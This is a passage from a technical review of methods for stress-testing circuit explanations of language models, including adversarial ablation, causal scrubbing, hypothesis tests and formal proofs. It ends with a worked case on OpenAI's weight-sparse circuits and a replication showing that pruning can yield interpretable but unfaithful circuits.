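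- **The worst tenth.** This is the average gap between circuit and model on the 10% of prompts where it is largest. Using the absolute gap keeps near-zero denominators from dominating, and an average over 20 prompts out of 200 is steadier than the single worst case. (Deliberately searching for inputs that break the circuit is a stronger test.)
- **Repeated discovery runs.** The researcher should repeat the search on new samples and report how the circuits' edges and held-out scores vary.

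Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the search on at least 100 redrawn datasets and tentatively propose an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A fixed threshold is stricter for small circuits. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit gives an index of 6/8, or 0.75, while replacing two in a twenty-edge circuit gives 18/22, or 0.82. Comparing circuits found on two halves of the same data is more informative, because their overlap indicates how much agreement the search can achieve when only the sample changes.

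The held-out scores matter more than the overlap if the aim is to explain behaviour. Geng and colleagues ran each search method 30 times per task, using 100 discovery prompts per run, separate from the evaluation prompts. In the reversals described earlier, the circuit with the better KL score did worse on new prompts. In one group of these reversals, choosing by KL score lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points when everything outside the circuit was set to zero.

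Combining repeated runs can also produce a better circuit than any single run. *Certified Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, repeats the search on many randomly reduced versions of the data and keeps only the components that the search selects consistently. In the copying experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the edges that appeared in the circuits for most prompt sets recovered at least 99% of those circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. They recommend keeping the edges that most runs select. This is a sensible starting point, because requiring an edge to appear every time could discard useful edges that some searches happened to replace with others.

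## What a larger stress check should contain

A stress check is an evaluation designed to make a circuit claim fail. Adding prompts of the same kind rarely does that, so a larger check should also vary the kind of prompt, the conditions under which researchers search for the circuit, and how they ablate the rest of the model. Some of its many results will look good by chance, so researchers should set the passing thresholds in advance.

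### Harder inputs

The experimenter changes one property of the prompts at a time, keeping the rule that determines the right answer the same. For the indirect-object task, the changes might look like this.

| Change | Example | What a failure suggests the circuit lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Template | "Mary was at the store with John. John gave a drink to" | Parts that handle other sentence structures |
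| Length | Two unrelated sentences before the names | Parts that carry information over longer distances |
| Distractors | A third person who takes no part in the exchange | Parts that discard irrelevant names |
| Rare tokens | Uncommon names | Parts that the model needs only for unfamiliar words |

The experimenter also has to test the intact model on the new prompts, because a circuit can't explain a behaviour the model doesn't have. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a version of their copying task in which the answer came before the repeated words instead of after them, and the model got 0% right.

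They also removed the ten unrelated words that separate the two appearances of the pattern, and searched for a new circuit in Pythia-160M.

| Accuracy | On prompts without distractors | On prompts with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found without distractors | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit found with distractors | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

Each circuit loses only two to four points on the other kind of prompt, which the paper treats as nearly complete transfer. Transfer is less even when measured as a share of the full model's accuracy. The circuit found with distractors keeps 94% of the model's accuracy on prompts with distractors and all of it on the shorter prompts without them. The circuit found without distractors keeps 94% on prompts without distractors but only 81% on prompts with them, so it probably lacks something the model uses when there are distractors.

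Rare words made a larger difference in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits found on the rarer words in the study got 92.1% right on the more common ones, but circuits found on common words got only 71.7% right on rarer ones, although the full model does well on both. An evaluation that used only common words would have missed this gap. On subject-verb agreement, however, the difference reversed in four of the five models, so rare words are not always the harder test.

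### Searching for the worst inputs

Planned variations only cover weaknesses that the researcher thought of. To find others, the researcher can score the circuit on a large random sample, sort the prompts by the gap between the circuit's output and the full model's, and read the ones with the largest gaps. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits: the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and a circuit that predicts the next parameter name in Python documentation, found in a smaller model.

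For each task, one study paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, giving a million pairs. For each pair, it resample-ablated everything outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

| KL divergence | Greater-than | Documentation | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.09 | 3.91 | 5.15 |
| 95th percentile | 3.77 | 6.66 | 7.99 |
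| 99th percentile | 4.23 | 8.03 | 9.25 |
| Maximum | 5.31 | 12.07 | 14.64 |

The study sets no threshold for failure, so it gives percentiles but not the share of inputs on which each circuit fails. The averages are already high, which may be more worrying than the extremes. If the unit is nats, a divergence of about 5 means the circuit typically gives the model's most likely words less than a hundredth of the probability that the model gives them. But Wang and colleagues built the indirect-object circuit to explain the choice between two names, and KL divergence also penalises differences on every other word. The free pairing makes the test harder too, because a corrupted prompt can differ in its object and place as well as its names.

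The worst prompts for the indirect-object circuit often involved a romantic object, "kiss" or "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some normally dormant parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The dataset has only eight objects, chosen with equal probability, so these two appear in a quarter of the prompts, although the researchers describe such objects as possibly a small fraction of inputs. Evidently, a model can behave differently on a quarter of an evaluation set without anyone noticing it in the average.

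For the documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called `file`. In those pairs, the circuit predicted `file` even though the clean prompt did not contain it. Some part of the model outside the circuit must therefore be able to add a parameter name to the output. This failure depends on the replacement activations as much as on the input, so the experimenter should rerun the worst prompts with other replacements before attributing the failure to the prompts.

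The greater-than circuit did much better. It diverged most from the full model when a clean prompt with a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, was paired with a corrupted prompt ending in 01, which allows almost any. Even in the ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's.

A pattern among ten bad prompts is only a hypothesis. To test it, the researcher should write new pairs of prompts that differ only in the suspected feature and check whether the gap appears again.

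The size of the sample limits what such a search can rule out, and no random sample can bound the worst case. Since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%, the largest gap among 59 independent prompts is an upper bound on the 95th percentile, with 95% confidence. The same bound for the 99th percentile takes 299 prompts. The largest gap is often a loose bound, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,282 prompts, the sample's 96th percentile can be used to bound the 95th instead. Their million pairs reuse the same 1,000 clean prompts, so they count the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples.

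### Scoring every circuit on every condition

Most searches return one circuit for a task. Rai and colleagues point out that this assumes a single mechanism, because the search averages each part's score over all the prompts without checking whether the model handles every prompt the same way. A researcher can test this assumption by dividing the prompts into conditions, finding a circuit for each, and testing every circuit on every condition.

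Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the most thorough example. Their copying experiments used five sets of prompts. Four sets each used words from a different frequency band, based on how often each word occurs in the models' training data, and the fifth was a control that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They matched the bands for word length and used only lowercase words, so that frequency was the main difference. They ran three searches per prompt set in each of five models, which produced the 75 circuits.

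Every circuit did better than 100 random sets with the same number of edges, but these sets were an easy comparison because the researchers drew edges uniformly, without requiring them to form connected paths from input to output. Ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands (average Jaccard index of 0.385 versus 0.366). The gap is statistically reliable and could mean that the model handles common and rare words by different mechanisms.

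To test that idea, they added the edges found in only one condition to the shared core. If those edges did something specific to their own band, they should help much more there than elsewhere. The study measures this with transfer efficiency,

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the edges' own condition}}.$$

In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 75.6 points on the edges' own condition and 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. In the other models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 96%. Only 1% to 2% of these supposedly specific edges appeared in all three searches of their own band, so most of them result from chance in the search.

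A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. The researchers therefore built a task in which the model uses two mechanisms. Each prompt starts with one of two cues. After one cue, the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and after the other, it should ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Of ten small transformers trained on this task, seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the later attention heads damaged only copying, and ablating the later MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers. They then ran their usual search and tests on these six models.

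| | Two searches, same mechanism | Two searches, different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy of one circuit on the other's prompts | about 100% | 57.7% |

The scoring compares the answers given by the two rules, so 57.7% is not far above guessing. Transfer efficiency between the mechanisms was −6%. This control makes the result for word frequency much more convincing, although it comes from tiny models whose parts have unusually distinct roles. In the Pythia models, the tests could reliably detect advantages of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so they may have missed smaller differences between bands.

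Two searches of the same band in Pythia-1.4B produced circuits with very different edges, yet each worked about as well on the other's test prompts as on its own, so it would be a mistake to call any one of these subgraphs "the" copying circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the difference: the search is noisy, several small subgraphs can compute the same thing, and the model may contain several separate routes to the answer. They find direct support for the first two but not the third. The necessity results count against complete, separate routes, because an untouched second route should have kept the model working after one circuit was removed. More likely, the circuits share some indispensable edges and differ in the rest.

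### Ablating parts of the complement

The standard sufficiency test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose the circuit adds 4 to the logit difference, while outside it, part P adds 6 and part Q subtracts 6.

| Outside the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| P and Q both active | 4 |
| P and Q both ablated | 4 |
| Only P ablated | −2 |
| Only Q ablated | 10 |

The circuit gets a perfect score even though P and Q each have a larger effect than the circuit does. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that both parts should count as important in such a case. A circuit that omits them can still pass the usual sufficiency test, but the stronger claim people often have in mind, that the rest of the model doesn't matter, is false.

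To test the stronger claim, the experimenter ablates subsets of the complement, or ablates parts only partially. For each part $i$ outside the circuit, they choose a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 and use the activation

$$a_i' = r_i a_i + (1 - r_i)\tilde{a}_i,$$

where $a_i$ is what the part computes and $\tilde{a}_i$ is the replacement. The intact model has every $r_i$ at 1, and the standard test has every $r_i$ at 0. If the complement is irrelevant, the output should stay about the same for every combination in between.

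Trying every combination is impossible, so the simplest approach is to choose the numbers at random, which gives every combination some chance of being checked. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) does this while training a decomposition of a model's weights into simple pieces.

Ablating random sets of parts reveals large cancellations but tends to miss the worst ones. Suppose that, outside the circuit, 50 parts each add 1 to the logit difference and 50 each subtract 1. Ablating each part with probability one half typically shifts their total by about 5 in either direction. If the circuit contributes 4, the answer will be wrong in about a fifth of trials, often enough to notice easily. Ablating the 50 supporting parts would lower the logit difference to −46, but a random draw will almost never pick that set.

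Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the $r_i$ by gradient ascent to make the output differ as much as possible from the original model's. It can change only the pieces the method labelled unimportant on that input. When they trained with random ablations alone, an adversary could make the output worse than random guessing.

Training against the adversary helped only up to a point. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method used about 205 pieces of the weight matrices at each token. The adversary produced a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 with 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 with 80 steps and 40.2 with 320 steps. A robustness figure therefore means little without the number of steps.

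Circuits can also interfere with each other. If one circuit explains the model on one group of prompts and a second circuit explains it on another, a model that keeps both circuits should still work on both groups. Bushnaq and colleagues need this property to combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model. Without this requirement, someone could invent a separate component for every prompt that reproduces the model's answer but not how the model computed it. Such a lookup table would pass any test that keeps only the component for the current prompt. Running the union of two circuits adds little compute to the check, since it takes one extra ablation per pair.

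### Why the adversary needs restrictions

An unrestricted adversary can break a circuit that most people would accept. Models often contain more small mechanisms than neurons, and the inactive ones add a little random interference to every computation. This interference normally cancels out, but an adversary that can choose a different ablation for every prompt will remove only the part that helps the right answer on that prompt and leave the part that hurts it.

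Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each raise or lower the logit difference by 0.01, at random on each prompt. Together they usually change it by about 1. On a single prompt, about half of them raise it, so the adversary can lower it by about 50 by ablating those. Across 200 prompts, most parts raise it on some and lower it on others, so an adversary that must use the same ablation on all of them can lower the average by at most about 2.8. P and Q in the earlier example have the same effect on every prompt, so this restriction does not protect them.

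Bushnaq and colleagues restrict their adversary in this way when they evaluate a decomposition, using one set of numbers for a whole batch of prompts. They think requiring complete robustness is too strict, but have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations someone might realistically perform when studying or editing the model.

A sensible further step in a circuit test is to score the parts the adversary chose on new prompts. In the example with random interference, the damage would average zero on those prompts. If the damage persists, the effect is systematic, and the chosen parts are good candidates to add to the circuit.

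After a circuit passes a necessity test, ablation can also help search for substitutes. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while ablating other sets of 20 edges did far less damage. The paper then repeated the search with the circuit deleted and found no strong backup circuit. This supports the necessity claim, although a search can miss a backup that appears only in combination.

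### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

An explanation of a circuit normally includes a claim about what information each part carries. Causal scrubbing tests this claim. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, an explanation of a network determines which activations one can replace with activations from other inputs without changing the behaviour.

The following procedure tests the claim that a head passes on whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and nothing else that matters.

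1. For each part of the circuit, state which property of the prompt its output depends on.
2. For each test prompt, draw another prompt that has the same property, and use the part's activation from that prompt. The head's activation on "The keys near the cabinet" could come from "The dogs near the tree".
3. For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, use activations from random prompts.
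4. Measure how much of the model's performance remains.

If the head responds to a final "s" rather than to a plural subject, the test can reveal it. "The children near the cabinet" also has a plural subject, so the explanation allows the head's activation on that prompt to be swapped in, but the swap would wrongly make the model more likely to predict "is". An ordinary ablation would show only that the head affects the model's output.

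*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) describes causal scrubbing as a way to test what information is present at each part of a model and how the model combines it. Redwood applied it to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. Geiger (2025) treats causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis as special cases of one theory of causal abstraction, which relates a detailed mechanism to a simpler description of it.

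A vague explanation can get a good score without being tested. If every part is said to depend on the entire prompt, no swaps are permitted, so the model's performance cannot fall. The result should therefore include a measure of how much the experimenter could change under the explanation. The check should also include swaps that should change the output if the explanation is right. For example, replacing a head's activation for a singular subject with one for a plural subject should make the verb plural. If it doesn't, the head may not be carrying the subject's number.

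Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a related test on whole layers. They took the residual stream at the final position of a prompt from one frequency band and inserted it into a prompt from another. At the best layer, every model except the smallest gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. In the first three layers, the swap never transferred the answer. The representations are therefore interchangeable between bands at the point where they hold the answer, which edge overlap could not have shown.

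### Statistical tests with stated null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is an assumption that a test rejects only when the results would be unlikely if it were true. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed five such tests for circuits and used a significance level of 5%.

| Test | Null hypothesis | A good circuit should |
|---|---|---|
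| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Keep the null |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the score on a prompt is unrelated to the intact model's score | Keep the null |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge of the circuit usually changes the score more than removing an edge known to be irrelevant | Keep the null for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness | Reject the null |
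| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating at most 90% of random circuits | Reject the null |

The minimality test needed irrelevant edges, so a random path was added to the circuit and its new edges were assumed to do nothing. The other comparisons used 100 random circuits built from paths between the input and the output. Those circuits are a fairer control than scattered edges. The real circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show that it would beat more than 90% of all such random circuits.

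Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled models, whose correct circuits are known, and four came from trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated sequences | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
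| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The four discovered circuits still did far better than chance. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. Ablating any of the four did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The documentation circuit failed this necessity test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

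The minimality failures were substantial. The researchers could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Ablating either circuit with activations from paired prompts also did more damage than ablating the entire model, possibly because parts that oppose the right answer remain active when only the circuit is ablated. Zero-ablation did not produce this effect, which is another reason to use several replacement values.

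Failing to reject a null hypothesis is weak evidence for it, because a test with too few prompts will fail to reject almost any null. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. To demonstrate equivalence, a researcher should make non-equivalence the null. If the circuit and the model are equally likely to outscore each other, the test needs about 214 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that the circuit outscores the model between 40% and 60% of the time.

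The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 10 above it on half the prompts and 10 below on the other half passes. The independence test can pass a circuit even when the behaviour survives its ablation. This happens when the ablated model gets the same high score on every prompt, because a constant score is independent of the intact model's scores. A larger stress check should therefore report an effect size alongside each test.

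### From samples to proofs

Comparing a circuit with random sets of parts has since become common, as in the studies by Li and Subramani and by Bayat Makou and colleagues. More recent work has also tried to replace samples with proofs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that can prove statements about a network's output over a whole range of inputs. For a circuit $C$, a model $M$ and a tolerance $\delta$, they prove that

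$$\|M_C(z) - M(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the range}.$$

They can prove the same kind of bound over a continuous range of replacement activations. Their experiments used small image models, with a separate circuit for each of 100 batches of images. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by checking sampled inputs, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance over the full range of nearby images. For circuits found with zero- or mean-ablation, 33% to 63% stayed within the tolerance over the full range of replacements. Circuits found with the proof method always stayed within the tolerance and were of similar size.

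They also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". In one of their examples, a model outputs the exclusive-or of three nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The correct output is the second input. Node 1 equals the second input, and nodes 2 and 3 both equal the first input, so they cancel. The circuit of all three nodes is correct, and removing any single node breaks it, so it passes a minimality test that removes one part at a time. But removing nodes 2 and 3 together leaves a correct circuit of one node. A minimality test should therefore also remove groups of parts.

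Hadad and colleagues prove that removing one part at a time is enough under monotonicity, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Unlike ordinary faithfulness scores, the proof method guarantees monotonicity if the range of replacement values includes every value the inputs can produce, in any combination. However, a proof-based search took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit on these small models, while sampling took under a second, and the available software can't yet handle current language models.

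### A protocol in order

The following protocol combines ideas from the studies above. No one has validated it as a whole. The thresholds are reasonable starting points that a researcher can change before seeing any results.

1. **Write down the claim.** It should name the circuit, the unit and token positions, the metric, the replacement values and the conditions it covers. Sufficiency might require at least 80% recovered and no more than 120%, and necessity at most 20% remaining. The circuit stays fixed from this point on.

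2. **Test the intact model.** Conditions in which the model itself can't do the task tell us nothing about the circuit, so the researcher should drop them now and list them in the report.

3. **Run both basic tests on new prompts.** Twenty templates with 100 prompts each give 2,000 prompts. Three replacement values are enough to start with: activations from paired prompts, activations from random prompts, and means. Each score needs a confidence interval that treats templates as the unit.

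4. **Run the controls.** The circuit should beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits of matched size and type, made from connected paths. Ablating it should also harm its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does, if the claim is that it serves only this task.

5. **Score each condition separately.** Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches per condition, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. A model with two known mechanisms should go through the same procedure, to show that it can detect a difference. If a sound circuit faces ten conditions at a 5% significance level, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one by accident, so the level for each should be 0.5%.

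6. **Ablate parts of the complement.** The researcher tries 100 random subsets and then an adversary with a fixed number of steps and one ablation for all prompts. New prompts decide whether the damage is real.

7. **Search for the worst inputs.** A sample of 1,000 prompts, each with ten different replacements, is a reasonable size. The researcher reads the worst cases and tests any pattern on newly written prompts.

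8. **Look for substitutes if the necessity test fails.** This means ablating the circuit, repeating the search, and ablating whatever it finds together with the circuit.

Scoring one circuit takes less compute than one might expect. Compute in the table is given in model runs, with each adversary step equal to three runs because it also needs a gradient.

| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
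| Both tests, three replacement values | 2 × 3 × 2,000 prompts | 12,000 |
| Random circuits, both tests | 2 × 100 circuits × 200 prompts | 40,000 |
| Random subsets of the complement | 100 subsets × 200 prompts | 20,000 |
| Adversary | 5 starts × 20 steps × 200 prompts × 3 | 60,000 |
| Worst inputs | 1,000 prompts × 10 replacements | 10,000 |
| Total | | 142,000 |

With prompts of 20 tokens, this is about $4.5 \times 10^{16}$ operations for a model with 8 billion parameters, or under ten minutes on a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second. Real runs will take longer, especially if they ablate single edges. Repeating the search usually takes much more compute. The Pythia study used about 736 GPU-hours for its 75 circuits, or roughly ten GPU-hours each. A researcher with limited compute should therefore run every scoring stage and search fewer conditions.

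A larger stress check should include separate verdicts on sufficiency and necessity. A claim about the mechanism needs further evidence, such as correct predictions of new failures in the intact model.

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Rejected | On the original kind of prompt, the whole confidence interval misses the threshold under every replacement value, or the circuit does no better than the random circuits |
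| Undecided | On the original kind of prompt, an interval includes the threshold, or the replacement values named in the claim give conflicting results |
| Supported only on this distribution | The circuit passes on the original kind of prompt but fails, or gives an unclear result, on another condition that the model can handle |
| Supported | The circuit passes in every condition, under every replacement value named in the claim, and beats the controls |

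If ablating part of the model outside the circuit causes systematic damage, that is enough to reject the claim that the rest of the model is irrelevant, but not the narrower claim that the circuit is sufficient.

By these rules, the circuit that Rai and colleagues found for questions about the first item in a list would be supported only for that kind of question, judging by its faithfulness, which collapsed on questions about the eighth item. The sufficiency of the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B would be undecided if the claim covered both resampling and mean ablation, because they did well under resampling but badly under mean ablation.

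## A worked case: tiny circuits in weight-sparse models

In November 2025, OpenAI published circuits small enough to draw in full, and described one as both sufficient and necessary for its task. In February 2026, Jacob Drori, an Anthropic fellow, repeated the method on other models and found that it can produce neat circuits that don't match what the model does. OpenAI had checked its circuits in more ways than most studies do, so the dispute shows which checks protect against a misleading circuit.

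### Training with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only the largest weights in each matrix could stay nonzero. They tightened this limit over the first half of training, until the sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1,000. A neuron in such a model has a few dozen connections. Most of their models had eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 entries, called channels. These models were trained on Python code, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

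According to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main advantage of this constraint is that we can be certain that few parts interact and that no stray weights connect unrelated features. The main disadvantage is the extra compute: Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

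### Searching for the smallest circuit

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, it chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, and in another, between `in` and a colon to continue a loop. For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it.

Each node is a single entry of a vector at a place where a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back. One neuron is a node, for example, and so is one entry of a head's query. In the paper, the search for a circuit is called pruning.

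1. Give every node a number between −1 and 1, and keep the node if its number is positive.
2. Fix each deleted node at its average activation over the pretraining data, and run the model on the task.
3. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda k,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each node. (A keep-or-delete switch has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve.)

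4. Choose the number of nodes at which the task loss is exactly 0.15. If the loss were the same on every prompt, the circuit would give the right answer a probability of about 86%.
5. Rescale and shift the output scores, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in dense ones.

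The search optimises for correct answers and never compares the circuit with the intact model. The team used 256 pruning runs to tune the settings for each combination of model and task, and results were poor at first but improved dramatically by the end. Learned pruning gave much smaller circuits than picking the nodes with the largest estimated effects. It may find the relevant nodes more reliably, or it may be better at exploiting the test.

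### Closing a string

The clearest example is the circuit for closing a string, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it, so the model's prediction of the closing mark has to depend on the opening one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how the circuit works.

The two kinds of opening mark start in separate residual channels. Two neurons in the first MLP block combine these channels into a detector, which responds to either mark, and a classifier, which distinguishes between them.

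| Token | Detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double mark | Positive | Positive |
| Opening single mark | Positive | Negative |
| Other tokens | Near zero | Near zero |

A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark rather than the words in between, and copies its type to the final position. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single mark.

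This explanation assumes that the head's query is the same for every prompt. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at a constant value and running the model on pretraining text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The increase was about 82% smaller with the constant, which supports this step of the explanation on ordinary text as well as on the task.

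The circuit passed the sufficiency test by construction, because the search kept only circuits that reached the target loss with everything else fixed at its mean. The necessity test is more informative, since the search did not optimise for it. When the team ablated the pruned circuits and left the rest of the model intact, the loss became far worse. Ablating larger circuits raised it slightly more. For string closing, OpenAI reports that the few connections in the diagram are enough to do the task and that the model fails if they are deleted.

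Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee such a result. In the activation-sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, ablating circuits of 20 neurons reduced the probability of the right word to a fifth or less on only 11 of 16 prompts. Showing that the string circuit is also specific would require running a matched random control and measuring how removing the circuit affects the other 19 tasks.

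### Counting brackets

In another task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. The circuit begins with channels that respond to opening brackets. An attention head in an early layer averages this signal over the context and writes the result to residual channel 1249, where a larger value indicates deeper nesting. A later head uses this value to determine whether the model closes two brackets.

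Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets because the result also depends on how much other text there is. As a made-up example, suppose the model closes two brackets whenever opening brackets make up more than 15% of the tokens.

| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Share | Brackets closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 10% | One, correctly |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 20% | Two, correctly |
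| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 5% | **One, wrongly** |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 14 | 21% | **Two, wrongly** |

Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of error from the circuit and then found them in the intact model. When they made a nested list very long, the model closed only one bracket, and these errors followed the activation of channel 1249. When they added a misleading code comment before a flat list, the model closed two brackets.

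This is stronger evidence than either ablation test because the model ran unaltered. It computed every activation itself, so the errors can't come from a distorted residual stream or a lucky combination of replacement values. The search had not optimised for these errors either. If the model counted its open brackets, it would make no error on the long list, so the experiment also separates two explanations that make the same predictions on ordinary prompts.

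The long-list error also appeared in dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack doesn't depend on a peculiarity of sparse models. Since models with other weights make the same error, the error alone can't identify these particular nodes. The evidence linking it to them is that channel 1249's activation tracked the errors.

The description of the bracket circuit is also a simplification. The channels it covers have 283 edges to the rest of the network, but it omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that add another 1,217. To shorten the description, the researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate. One removed part was a later attention layer that seemed to amplify the signal in channel 1249. Setting the layer's contribution to zero raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.004 nats per token, while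 replacing it with a linear function of the earlier signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. This supports the claim that the layer mostly amplifies the signal. But the researchers warn that rescaling is a powerful intervention that can hide several features sharing the same nodes, and they say they used it only where the computation was truly redundant.

### What the researchers conceded

Gao and colleagues write that mean-ablation measures faithfulness imperfectly and that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing, which their circuits do not fully pass. Causal scrubbing requires stricter replacement values outside the circuit and also requires swapping activations inside it between equivalent inputs.

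The researchers tested this second requirement by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. If a node means "inside a double-quoted string" and nothing more, its exact strength shouldn't matter. Many circuits still worked after this change, but others did not, and the results were noisy. Some failures occur because a node needs more than two values. One node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Other nodes may carry information that the explanation leaves out.

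### The replication

Drori's post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, first reproduces OpenAI's main result. The replication used three tasks and transformers with only two layers, trained on simple stories.

- In the pronoun task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- A simplified indirect-object task has prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right pronoun refers to the first person.
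- In the question task, the model chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

On the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the question task, only two did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori found that setting deleted nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their means, so he used zeros for the rest of the project. A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite in similar experiments. Both results are possible, as the earlier examples of constants and rarely active parts showed.

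Drori then looked for ways in which a circuit could do well without reflecting the model.

Drori tested pruning on a nonsensical version of the pronoun task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, "when rita went to the woods," had to be followed by another "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

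Part of the nonsense circuit may be real. The model already distinguishes male names from female ones to choose pronouns, so the search only had to find a route from that distinction to the wrong words. Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes. The difference is larger than it looks because the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with size. With 10,000 candidate nodes, there are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ sets of 10 but about $4 \times 10^{87}$ sets of 30. A nonsense task can therefore serve as a control for circuit size, since a 10-node circuit is more convincing if the search needs 30 nodes to produce a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

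In the intact model, one head attends strongly from the end of the prompt to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit had no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the value nodes the search kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over all tokens contains little besides the name. The circuit therefore gives the right answer without including the attention step that the intact model uses to find the name.

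Pruning changed what some nodes represented. One node in the question circuit separated questions from statements in the pruned model. In the intact model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question, so it could not have been helping to choose the punctuation. Similarly, a node in the indirect-object circuit tracked the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but in the intact model its activation at the final token didn't depend on that name.

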